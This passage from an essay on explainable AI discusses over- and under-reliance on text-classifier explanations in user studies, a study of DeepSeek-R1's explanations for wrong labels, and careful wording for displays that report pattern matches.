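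Neither the AXPLR paper nor Hase and Bansal report how often people caught the classifier's mistakes. The total scores reported for the hotel experiment could be the same for someone who trusted the classifier on every review and someone who ignored it and judged well. A direct test would show people correct and incorrect labels and count how many of each they accept, with and without explanations.

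In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, classify texts and explain its labels. When the label was wrong, the explanation mentioned more words that a simple linear classifier counted as evidence against its own prediction. Such words might warn readers that a label is wrong, but the study had no human participants. The result may also partly reflect disagreements between the two models, because when DeepSeek-R1 chooses a different label from the linear classifier, words that support DeepSeek-R1's label are likely to count as contradicting evidence.

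Over-reliance means trusting a classifier or an explanation when it is wrong. In the 2018 study, students who had seen LIME explanations for the first photograph were confident enough to answer 71.5% of the questions, up from 39.8%, but their precision fell from 61.5% to 57.5%. The participant who counted red and green words relied on the hotel review classifier in a similar way. Counting fails when most of the coloured words support the wrong label.

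People can also rely on a classifier too little. Participants in the hotel experiment averaged less than 7 out of 10 with help from classifiers that scored 8.2 or 9.4. Telling them to be more sceptical might therefore have lowered their scores. They needed to know which predictions to doubt, and they apparently couldn't work that out from the patterns.

### Wording that reports a match

A display can at least avoid claiming more than the method has shown. In the earlier example of 50 messages that match the SiPix pattern, an accurate note for one of them would be:

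> This message contains "awarded a SiPix", which matches the pattern "a positive word, closely followed by a determiner, and then by a proper noun". Annotators marked 45 of the 50 matching messages in our collection as spam. We have not tested whether the classifier uses this pattern.

The program could also report how many of the 50 messages the classifier flagged. Using the word "because" requires more evidence, either that the classifier computes its label from the pattern or that breaking the pattern in edit tests removed the label.

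The layout should make the same distinction. A pattern directly under the label "spam" looks like a reason even if the caption doesn't call it one. A separate heading, such as "Patterns found in this message", would be more neutral, and a link to the five harmless messages that also match would show readers that the pattern can be wrong. If the evidence comes from an anchor, the note should say that the rule doesn't cover messages without the anchor's words, since people forced to guess may otherwise apply it to them.

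The AXPLR, anchors, and Hase and Bansal experiments didn't compare captions, so they don't show how much careful wording would help. Researchers could easily test this by showing two groups the same matches, with a "because" caption for one group and the note above for the other, and asking both what the classifier would do if the matched phrase were removed.
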